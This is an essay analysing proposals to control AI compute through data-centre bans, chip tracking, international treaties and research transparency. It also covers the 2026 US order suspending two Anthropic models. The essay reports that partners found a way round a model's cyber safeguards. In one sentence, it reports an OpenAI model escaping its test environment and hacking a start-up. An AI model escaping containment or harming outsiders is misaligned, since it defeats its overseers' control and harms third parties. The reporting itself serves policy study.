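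A new American developer would be in a worse position than any of them. It could not build a site, and the owners of existing ones would have little reason to rent it 145,000 chips when established customers wanted the same space. Rental prices had already risen about 30% by May 2026 without a ban. Another 30% rise would increase the cost of the five-year contract in the earlier example from $8.5 billion to about $11 billion. The ban would therefore limit the leaders' progress but also protect them from new domestic competitors.

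If American AI progress slowed, foreign developers such as Chinese companies might catch up more easily, even without new chips. American companies could also build data centres abroad, as several already do. A ban in one country might then move large training runs to places where that country has less control, unless the ban also covered its companies' foreign sites.

The local measures that passed in November 2026 have a narrower effect, because a company that cannot build in one county can look for land in another. Large developers can do this more easily. Anthropic and Fluidstack have spread their programme over five sites, so losing one would delay only part of it. A start-up with borrowed money might not survive losing its only site. Local bans could still slow everyone if most places with enough electricity adopted them.

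In the study of 775 projects, about 12% had reported serious setbacks, most often because of politics and regulation in the host country or a lack of money, power, staff or chips. In the Netherlands, environmental rules repeatedly disrupted planning. Richardson and colleagues did not compare the effects on large and small developers, so we can't tell from their figures whether these obstacles protected the leaders. The findings do suggest that refusing permits can stop individual projects without any new law on AI.

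### Public data centres and laws on developers

European governments are trying to add capacity rather than limit it. The European Commission presents public support for data centres as a way to reduce dependence on other countries. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", funded with about €30 billion of public and private money.

This sum, roughly $35 billion, is large for public computing but small compared with what the leading companies spend. The New Carlisle campus alone is estimated to have cost about as much. If the seven European sites bought compute at the same price, they would have about 700,000 H100-equivalents in total, or 100,000 each. One site could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 145 days if a single developer had the whole site to itself. By the time the sites open, a frontier run will need considerably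 more compute than Grok 4's did.

The rules for sharing the machines will therefore matter as much as their number. If each site divides its capacity among hundreds of universities and companies, many more people will be able to study and adapt models, but none will be able to train at the frontier. If governments reserve a site for one project, they might add one developer to the group just behind the leaders, but they would have to choose that developer and justify the choice to everyone else. Whoever owned the sites, they would remain subject to American influence as long as they used Nvidia chips or American operators.

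The main laws on frontier AI in Europe and the United States impose duties on developers rather than rationing hardware. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's developer must test it for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

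These laws use compute to decide which developers have duties, but they do not limit how much compute anyone may use for training. Grok 4's training run used 50 times the European threshold, and the AI Act would have allowed a run a hundred times larger than Grok 4's. The two American laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they add little to a start-up's cost of entry. Testing and reporting are also cheap compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market, but the developer could still train the next one in another country.

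## What could still be trained or run outside controlled data centres?

Even a strict, worldwide system of data-centre control would leave some AI outside it. Anyone with a few servers could keep running already published models, and small groups could train modest new ones. A determined state might hide enough chips to repeat the largest training run of known size. Projects that link many small sites over the internet are still far from the frontier. But better training methods reduce the compute that all these groups need.

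### Published weights

The cost of training limits who can make a model, but once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them pays only for the machines to run the model. Scott Alexander wrote in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the latest open-weights models cost over $100 million to train.

The main requirement is memory, because the chips together have to hold all the model's parameters (also called weights). A parameter stored as an 8-bit number takes one byte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

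| Size of model | Memory for the weights | H100s needed | Price at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters, like Llama 3.1 405B | 405 gigabytes | 6 | $180,000 |
| 1 trillion, like Moonshot's Kimi K2 of 2025 | 1,000 gigabytes | 13 | $390,000 |
| 3 trillion | 3,000 gigabytes | 38 | $1.1 million |

These are minimums, because the chips also need some memory for the text they are processing. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would halve the memory needed for the weights, usually with some loss of quality. The chips for the largest model in the table would cost only about 1% of a $100 million training bill, and renting 13 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost $26 an hour. Leading open-weights models may now be larger than Kimi K2.

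Thirteen H100s are also too few to need registration under MIRI's treaty, so its inspectors would not know what a company was doing with a trillion-parameter model.

Smaller models need even less. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes two companies, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, that plan to rent people's home computers. Far Labs splits a model into pieces, runs them on several machines and combines the results. Both are aiming at smaller open models, and neither has yet shown that its service is fast and cheap enough at scale.

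Data-centre control would still limit how many copies of a published model people could run. This would hinder a company that wants to automate a whole industry, but would do much less to stop a criminal who needs only one copy to find a flaw in a hospital's software.

Users can also retrain a published model for a new purpose or to remove its safeguards. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban further training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would take about 73 days to reach that limit, so the treaty would permit many smaller changes.

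Governments could not recall open-weights models that had already been released, though they could stop developers from releasing more. Under Plan A, the United States and China would stop big companies from producing new open-weights models after 2030, but would not search for existing copies. Alexander considers this restriction a real loss of freedom, though perhaps a small one, because companies might not give away models that cost $10 billion to train anyway.

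The strength of the models left in circulation would depend on when the ban began. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models, which are about six months behind the American ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A ban in 2030 would therefore leave everyone with models roughly as capable as the best ones from mid-2029. If those models were already dangerous, the ban would come too late to keep them out of circulation.

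### Training across many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between how many sites hold a developer's chips and how many parties supply them. According to the paper, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across many sites but coordinated the work itself. INTELLECT-1, by contrast, had many contributors as well as many sites. A government could regulate a run like GPT-4.5's through one company, and the sites would probably be large enough to find. With many small contributors, it would have to deal with each of them or with whoever coordinated the run.

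Slow connections are the main technical difficulty. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine their results so they all start the next step with the same model.

Suppose that a model has 107 billion parameters and each group sends one 16-bit number for every parameter. Each exchange then involves at least 214 gigabytes. If the calculations for one step take 30 seconds, the time the chips spend working depends heavily on the connection:

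| Connection and frequency of exchange | Time for one exchange | Share of time spent calculating |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second, after every step | 4 seconds | 88% |
| 1 gigabit a second, after every step | 29 minutes | 2% |
| 1 gigabit a second, after every 500 steps | 29 minutes | 90% |

Exchanging results less often solves most of the problem because the chips can do hours of work between exchanges. But each group of chips changes its own copy of the model in the meantime, so the copies diverge. Combining them may give a worse model than the same amount of computing would have produced in one data centre.

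In July 2025, 0G Labs and the telephone company China Mobile used methods of this kind to train a 107-billion-parameter model (0G Labs, 2026). 0G Labs reports that its communication over 1-gigabit links was 357 times as efficient as the standard method. In the example above, that would cut the average exchange from 29 minutes a step to about five seconds. 0G Labs, which sells decentralised computing, calls the model the largest decentralised AI model on record.

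In 2026, 70 contributors trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, through the cryptocurrency network Bittensor. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) also describes a run in June in which the company Pluralis trained a model with only 8 billion parameters, but on thousands of different graphics processors, including some from gaming computers. The article presents such networks as a third competitor alongside the United States and China.

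The number of parameters is a poor guide to the size of these runs, because the amount of training data matters as much. A common rule of thumb is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words in the training data. By this rule, Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP correspond to about 15.6 trillion tokens. A model with 107 billion parameters would need about 59 trillion tokens to use as much training compute, and about 780 trillion to use as much as Grok 4.

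Alexander put the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale in July 2026. If he was comparing it with Grok 4, the run used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of MIRI's proposed ceiling. If he was comparing it with a frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP, it used about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is right at the ceiling. So decentralised training may soon exceed the strictest proposed limit, even though it is about a thousand times too small to produce a frontier model.

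This gap will not close unless decentralised runs grow faster than the frontier, which has been growing about fivefold a year. If they grew twentyfold a year, they would catch up in about five years. By then, somebody would also have to supply as many chips as the largest developers use. Better communication methods would not provide those chips, and Alexander notes that the largest decentralised run also used specialised AI chips.

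Governments could therefore still act against decentralised training by tracking sales of AI chips, but rules that apply only to large data centres would miss it. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that regulators need to design rules that detect and prevent such illicit training.

### Phones, laptops and gaming computers

Someone who could not get AI chips might try to use ordinary devices instead. The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world today. If about 8 billion are in use, that is 400 to 800 million devices. Small chips have less memory and slower connections, so large numbers of them are far less useful than their combined speed suggests. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might just be able to enlist this many devices,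 but not secretly.

The estimate assumes today's devices and a single frontier model. It would change quickly in either direction:

- If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year and devices stay the same, next year's frontier model would take 25–50% of the world's phones and computers.
- If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, matching today's frontier would take only 0.2–0.4% of them after three years, or roughly 15 to 30 million.

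The second calculation is more relevant to a treaty meant to keep people below a fixed level of danger. Organising tens of millions of devices would still be very hard, but it would no longer require a large part of the world's hardware.

Consumer devices are also becoming more powerful. Alexander expects their total computing power to double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI greatly speeds up the economy. Before then, Plan A would redesign consumer chips so they could not train AI, limit production through tradable permits, or do both. People could keep the phones and laptops they already had.

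Gaming computers are a more serious problem than phones because a graphics processor does not have to be an H100 to be useful for training. Alexander's reassurance that a device costing less than $40,000, the price of an H100, does not contain one therefore does not rule out training on gaming computers. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that data-centre processors were only about three times as fast as consumer ones at training large models in 2025, and projects that they will be about five times as fast by 2035.

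At the 2025 ratio, replacing the 145,000 data-centre chips in the earlier training example would take about 435,000 consumer processors. Salad, an established company that rents out home computers, lists more than 60,000 active consumer processors a day. Even if they all performed as well as IAPS assumes and slow connections caused no delay, they would take about two years to finish the 100-day run.

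A state could buy far more. IAPS, a policy research institute, studied a scenario in which China stockpiles consumer processors to get around export controls. The stockpile would be enough to repeat GPT-4's training quickly, but not to keep up with the frontier. It would probably supply no more than a fifth of the compute China could expect from domestically made AI chips.

An agreement would have to specify which graphics processors counted as AI chips. If it included powerful gaming cards, inspectors would have to deal with many more owners, but leaving them out would let buyers collect a useful amount of compute without registering. MIRI's treaty leaves this decision to its technical body.

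### Better training methods

A fixed limit on compute allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year, which would cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 27 in three years. A developer who stayed within MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could then match a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, about 70% of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

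The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What 10²⁴ FLOP could match after three years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP could match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.0 years |
| Factor of 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.7 years |
| Factor of 5 | 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.9 years |

A higher ceiling would become ineffective much sooner. If governments set it at the size of Grok 4's run, developers could match a current model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP after about eight months of progress at the middle rate.

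Chips are also getting cheaper, with the price of computing falling 30% a year. If methods keep improving threefold a year as well, the cost of training a model to a given level of ability would fall by a factor of about 79 in three years. A model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $1.3 million.

Governments could lower the training-compute ceiling as methods improved. To keep permitted models from becoming more capable over three years, they would have to lower it from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s could perform that much computation in 27 days. The registration threshold would therefore have to fall too, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips.

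Epoch AI points out another problem with fixed compute thresholds such as the one in the EU's AI Act. As training runs grow, more models exceed the threshold, so regulators must either deal with many models or raise it. But raising it increases the danger from better methods, because it exempts models that are becoming more capable for their size. A regulator might therefore need to test some models below the threshold.

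It is uncertain whether methods would keep improving at the same rate under an agreement. Researchers made past improvements while their compute was growing rapidly, which let them test ideas in ever larger experiments. A ceiling would prevent many such experiments. Some methods also help only in large training runs, so a small group would gain little from them.

The two most detailed plans deal with this problem in opposite ways. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict research on better methods. Plan A would make AI research public and encourage companies to improve their models mainly by using more compute, which inspectors can see. Its creators hope companies will spend less on finding new methods if they cannot keep them secret. They also accept that people running a hidden project could read about any breakthrough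 as soon as everyone else did.

Publishing research makes a sudden advance by one company less likely, but publishing would be a serious mistake if somebody discovered a way to train dangerous AI on ordinary hardware. A research ban would reduce that risk only if governments could enforce it on small teams, which Scher and colleagues admit is difficult. Astral Codex Ten says that an agreement requiring no trust would become impossible once a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous model, because anyone might be hiding enough computers to do it. Plan A therefore aims to finish the work on AI safety within a decade or two.

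Forecasts about this are little more than guesses. Haiku (2025) asked users of the prediction site Metaculus, *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Thirteen forecasters gave a combined probability of 5%. An estimate from so few people is weak evidence, and even a 5% chance would matter a great deal to anyone who thought such a system could kill everyone.

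### Hidden state projects

A government has more ways to evade the controls than a private group, because it can divert chips before an agreement begins and order its officials to keep the diversion secret.

Plan A assumes that a hidden Chinese project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the project would hold 0.25% of the total. This is less than the 1.5% of chips that Plan A expects inspectors to miss. The 500,000 and 1.5% figures are consistent if the 1.5% refers to China's own chips and China has about 33 million.

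At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 500,000 H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 29 days, or complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 58 days. Plan A therefore could not reliably stop a cheating state from training a model like today's best. It relies on a truly dangerous model needing far more compute than today's best models.

The creators estimate that the hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that each leading developer had before the agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten, they concluded that it would need more than a decade to reach AI that could improve itself rapidly and give China a decisive advantage. One reader found it hard to believe that the project would take over ten years to do one year's work. Without an agreement, the same story has superintelligence arriving in 2031, only about a year after the pause would have begun.

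The creators replied that compute is a key driver of progress. In their story, the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, and about half of them are used for AI research and development. A project with 500,000 would need about 200 years to do as much computing as that half does in one year. It would not have to repeat all that work, because it could read the published research.

Their answer is reasonable, but it depends on methods improving slowly. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a project with a thirtieth of a leading developer's compute could reach the level that developer started from in about three years. It would still need to make further progress to reach superintelligence. Plan A relies on compute instead of new methods, which is meant to slow the improvement in methods. If that failed, the estimate of more than a decade would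 be much too long.

The project would also have to stay secret. Half a million H100s, at 1,450 watts each, would need about 725 megawatts before cooling, nearly as much as the city of San Diego uses on average. Newer chips with the same total computing power would need less, but a single site would still be hard to hide. If the government divided the chips among many sites, the slow connections between them would hold back training, and more people would know about the project.

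The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a hidden project would both remain undetected and progress fast enough to win. In a discussion with readers, its forecasters gave about a 10% chance that a project would secretly reach AI better than top human experts before 2040, and around a 50% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously weaker by then. These are judgements based on a model of AI progress, and no comparable agreement exists to test them against.

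The probabilities also apply only if governments adopt Plan A. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* predicts the plan's effects but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. If inspectors started later or the United States and China cooperated less, a hidden project would be more likely to succeed.

The AI Futures Project argues that cheating would not be worth attempting if its chance of success were below 10%. One reader objected that China might gain even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States in the meantime. For this reason, a low chance of success might not be enough to deter cheating. But if the United States discovered the project, it could leave the agreement and resume a race in which it had far more compute. China would also have to consider how likely it was to be caught, and how far behind it would then be.

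## Who would gain power if data centres were controlled?

Stopping a hidden project or a dangerous training run requires someone with the power to shut down data centres or decide who may use them. Whoever holds that power could also use it to stop a harmless project run by a rival or critic. This is the most serious objection for anyone who supports control for the sake of power equality, because the controller could gain the kind of unmatched power its supporters want to prevent.

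In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. This is the clearest case so far of a government switching off frontier AI, although the order restricted access to the models and did not apply to the data centres.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations working on cyberdefence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter it received from the Commerce Department on 12 June required it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company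 had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government did this with an "is informed" letter, in which BIS, the export-control agency, privately tells a single company that it needs a licence to export something. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that no other department had to approve the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not formally review this decision.

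The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. In the government's account, as told by the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the report came from Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

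The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to all foreigners. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers and never sees the weights or the code. BIS had not treated rented cloud computing as an export. The government could reply that foreign developers can use the answers for distillation. But the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to its source code.

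A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and removed the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, as well as computing capacity for testing and research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

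It is unclear whether politics influenced the decision. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. But Amazon's report was real, and the government relented after Anthropic changed the safeguards. If officials had published a standard for withdrawing a model, outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 failed it. In MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that a government must be able to block a model in extraordinary cases, but wants these decisions protected from political favouritism.

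The order also influenced companies that had not received one. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that, at the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. A presidential order of 2 June had called for a voluntary scheme in which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. After seeing a competitor lose its best model for 18 days, a developer will find it hard to treat such a scheme as voluntary.

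Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models if it follows a transparent and fair process set out in law. It objected that one department could block a model through a private letter without explaining the danger in detail.

### What Plan A would share

Plan A is meant to divide this power. Either the United States or China could halt the chips. Companies would publish their training methods, and other countries would receive a share of the world's compute when they joined. All developers would face the same limit, which would rise over time, so none could get far ahead.

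*Total research transparency* is the AI Futures Project's name for its preferred way of publishing methods. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* explains how it would work:

1. Companies would train models and run experiments only in special research data centres, which they would still own. American and Chinese auditors would monitor these sites. Other data centres would run only approved models.
2. One database at each research site would hold the weights, some of the training data and other sensitive information. Nobody could read it directly.
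3. A second database would hold everything else, including the code. Anyone could ask for information from it.
4. The site could send out only about a megabyte a second. People would bid for this capacity, and a free public database would keep a copy of everything they received.
5. Anyone could also buy computing time at the site and experiment on the newest models, with the same access as the companies' researchers.

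The data limit is meant to protect the weights from theft. Even using the entire connection, a thief would need 11.6 days to copy a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, out of the site. The public database would also contain a copy of whatever had left.

Publishing methods would help other companies partly catch up. The project's very rough guess is that about 67% of advances in methods would leak under this system. Improvements in training data would be harder to copy because much of the data would stay secret. If competitors learned 67% of a leading company's advances overall, the company could still keep about a third to itself.

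According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A's creators predict that if governments adopt the plan, about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader by 2035.

At least five companies already met the forecast's standard of a quarter of the leader's compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and the other four developers in Epoch AI's estimates each had more than a quarter of that, or 435,000. OpenAI had about 28% of the five companies' total. If nine companies each had exactly a quarter of the leader's compute, the leader would have 1 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.25), or about 31%, of the total for all ten, so its share of the group might be no smaller than it is now. The larger change would be in where the companies are, since the five are all American.

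A common ceiling would also leave some inequality. A company with a quarter of the leader's compute could eventually train an equally good model, but training would take four times as long if both used all their chips, and it could run only a quarter as many copies of the finished model.

Countries that received compute would be less independent than one might assume from the number of companies. A Brazilian or Indian developer could own its chips and know how to train a frontier model, yet still depend on both the United States and China to leave the chips running.

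### Why Plan A would ban new open weights

The ban on new open weights seems to contradict the aim of spreading AI. The main reason given for it is that removing a finished model's safeguards takes far less compute than training a similar model from published methods. A criminal group with a few servers could remove the safeguards but could not train the model. A hidden state project could also use published weights to avoid an expensive training run. Published methods would help it too, but it would still need many chips, which inspectors might find.

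*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* also argues that publishing methods would be better for checking whether a model has a secret agenda, because training code and data are much easier to audit than weights, which are still mostly an uninterpretable mass of numbers. Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that researchers have more techniques for examining weights than for finding problems in code and data. In reply, one of the plan's creators acknowledged that most of the training data would be in the closed database, so people could not fully audit it themselves.

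The ban would transfer power from people with enough hardware to run a model to the far fewer people with enough to train one. A university that could once download a model and study it on its own machines would have to buy time at a monitored research site, and the authorities could cut off its access.

An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that limiting advanced AI to a small number of closed models creates a few single points of failure, and that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. Plan A would address the first concern by having about ten companies instead of a few. It does less about the second, because a security team would have to use a company's model on that company's terms. In June, organisations using Mythos 5 for cyberdefence lost access to it at the same time as everyone else.

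### Could a government keep the restrictions and drop the sharing?

Scott Alexander is less confident than Plan A's other creators that the sharing would survive. He worries that a government could ban open weights and never require companies to publish their methods. Having developers in several countries might not help, because the United States can tell foreign companies to block American users, and he thinks they would comply. Some people would get round the block, but they would need technical skill.

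Governments also have less reason to keep the sharing than to keep the restrictions. The United States and China would each insist on seeing inside the other's data centres to check the agreement, but their own auditors could do this without telling the public anything. The leading companies would probably oppose publication too, since even the proposal's creators expect it to cut the companies' profits dramatically. Only other countries and the public would be left to defend the sharing, and they could not halt the chips.

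The creators' account of their priorities strengthens this criticism. In the discussion under their reply to Krier, one of them wrote that the agreement could still work with less than total research transparency. One alternative in *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would keep researchers and auditors inside a secure area and publish only reports that both governments had approved. The two states could still check each other, but outsiders would see only what the governments chose to release.

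*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier, a critic who writes on AI policy, as objecting that Plan A would let a "cadre of elites" decide what research to allow. The response originally listed this objection among his misrepresentations. It was later removed from the list as one of the more ambiguous cases, though the response still treats it as wrong or misleading.

Their main answer is that the US government already has these powers. The president can direct a company's work under the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence, or use export controls to stop it from offering a model. Officials can also find out what a data centre is doing if they want to. Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see much of the same information. If the government tried to block one company's model, outsiders could judge whether that model was more dangerous than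 its competitors.

The June order supports the first part of this answer, because the government needed no new chips or treaty to have two models disabled within hours. But another reader of the exchange noted that when the government uses an old law for a new purpose, it uses up political goodwill and might lose in court. In June it faced a lawsuit, doubts about its legal authority and hostile questions from both parties in Congress. A halt that the law had authorised in advance, and that officials could send straight to the chips, would avoid many of these obstacles.

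The proposal's answer is also weaker if a government adopts only some of the measures, because it relies on publication to restrain the government. If the government dropped publication, little of that restraint would remain. The agreement could reduce this risk by making the limits lapse if publication stopped, but the two governments would still have to honour that clause when it became inconvenient.

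The creators describe China as a state that would not gain concentrated power by default, since it is behind in the AI race. Friedman replies that this is true only of power over the world's leading technology, and that AI could still give the Communist Party more control over people in China. A halt shared by China and the United States would protect each government from the other, but it would not give the citizens of either country a way to stop their own government from misusing AI.

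### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Alexander made the comparison with controlled medicines to answer the charge of surveillance, not concentrated power. American patients can still buy a month's supply of Xanax for $14, though the controls cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional serious shortages. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from the middle to about the 95th percentile of US industries ranked by strictness of regulation. He had also asked a chip expert and Claude Fable, and the three estimates ranged from the 75th to the 97th percentile. Most people have no dealings with chip factories, so they would hardly notice the inspections.

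He also argues that much of the surveillance people fear already exists. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user's violent messages, months before the user killed eight people in Canada. Under Plan A, most ordinary AI services could run without keeping users' data, but only if they used models somewhat behind the frontier. Companies would have to keep records when customers used AI for dangerous research or to build robots and chips.

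The comparison with medicine regulation is less convincing when the concern is concentrated power. A shortage of one medicine harms the patients who need it, while a shortage of compute would affect every business that relied on AI. The American and Chinese governments would also want the best AI for their own armed forces and intelligence agencies while deciding how much everyone else could have, whereas medicine regulators do not compete with the pharmacies they inspect.

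### Who would hold the veto?

The possible arrangements differ in who can stop a developer, and in who can then overrule that decision.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a developer | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | The data centre's owner, within its contract | Courts, or another supplier that accepts the work |
| National licensing | One government | Its own courts and legislature |
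| Public ownership | The public body that allocates the machines | The government or legislature that funds it |
| Joint halt by either state | The United States or China | Nobody, unless the agreement allows an appeal |
| Joint halt by agreement | Both states together | Either state, by refusing |

Power would still be concentrated if data centres stayed in private hands. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes how OpenAI's early partnership with Microsoft gave it cloud computing at a fraction of the usual cost, but required it to commit billions of dollars to Microsoft's cloud and give up a share of its future revenue. Private owners are also subject to governments, so the first arrangement in the table can quickly turn into the second.

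The June order illustrates Schneier and Sanders's point that a focus on data centres hides the wider power of AI companies. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and one of its main compute suppliers, and it also developed competing models. A report by Amazon's researchers led to the order. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Even without improper influence, a large company can affect how a government uses its power over a competitor, and moving the off-switch from a company to the state would not change that.

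National licensing would work best if the law set clear standards and let developers appeal quickly. Congress has begun to consider a national power to shut down AI. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked a start-up. A law could be fairer to American companies than a private letter, but foreign customers would still have no vote on it.

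Lockwood's *The National Security Case for Public AI* quotes a definition of public AI from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator that includes publicly owned cloud infrastructure and model development, as well as utility-style regulation. A government that owned every data centre could stop a project by refusing it machines, but if there were also private data centres, a developer refused by one owner could apply to another.

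A joint halt lets states choose which mistake they fear more. Suppose that each holder of the switch has a 10% chance of ordering an unjustified halt and a 10% chance of refusing a necessary one, independently of the others:

| Rule | Chance of an unjustified halt | Chance that a necessary halt fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder decides | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two can halt | 19% | 1% |
| Both of two must agree | 1% | 19% |
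| Any of three can halt | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 3% | 3% |

Plan A uses the second rule and Buterin's soft pause uses the fourth, so both accept more unjustified halts to miss fewer justified ones. Requiring two votes out of three would reduce both kinds of mistake, but the United States and China would have to agree on a third body that neither could control. The two countries' decisions would also not be independent, because in a crisis each would have a reason to halt the other's chips and protect its own.

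None of these rules gives a vote to the many countries that import chips. IT for Change, an Indian non-profit that works on technology and development, asked in 2024 that nobody impose remote control of hardware without consensus. Under this principle, a government could refuse foreign off-switches in its data centres. But a single refusal could leave a large site outside the system, and a developer trying to avoid a halt would have good reason to move there. The United States and China could try to win consent by offering compute, as Plan A does, or by giving importing countries a vote on when to use the switch. Compute alone would be a weak guarantee, because the two states could later halt the chips they had provided.
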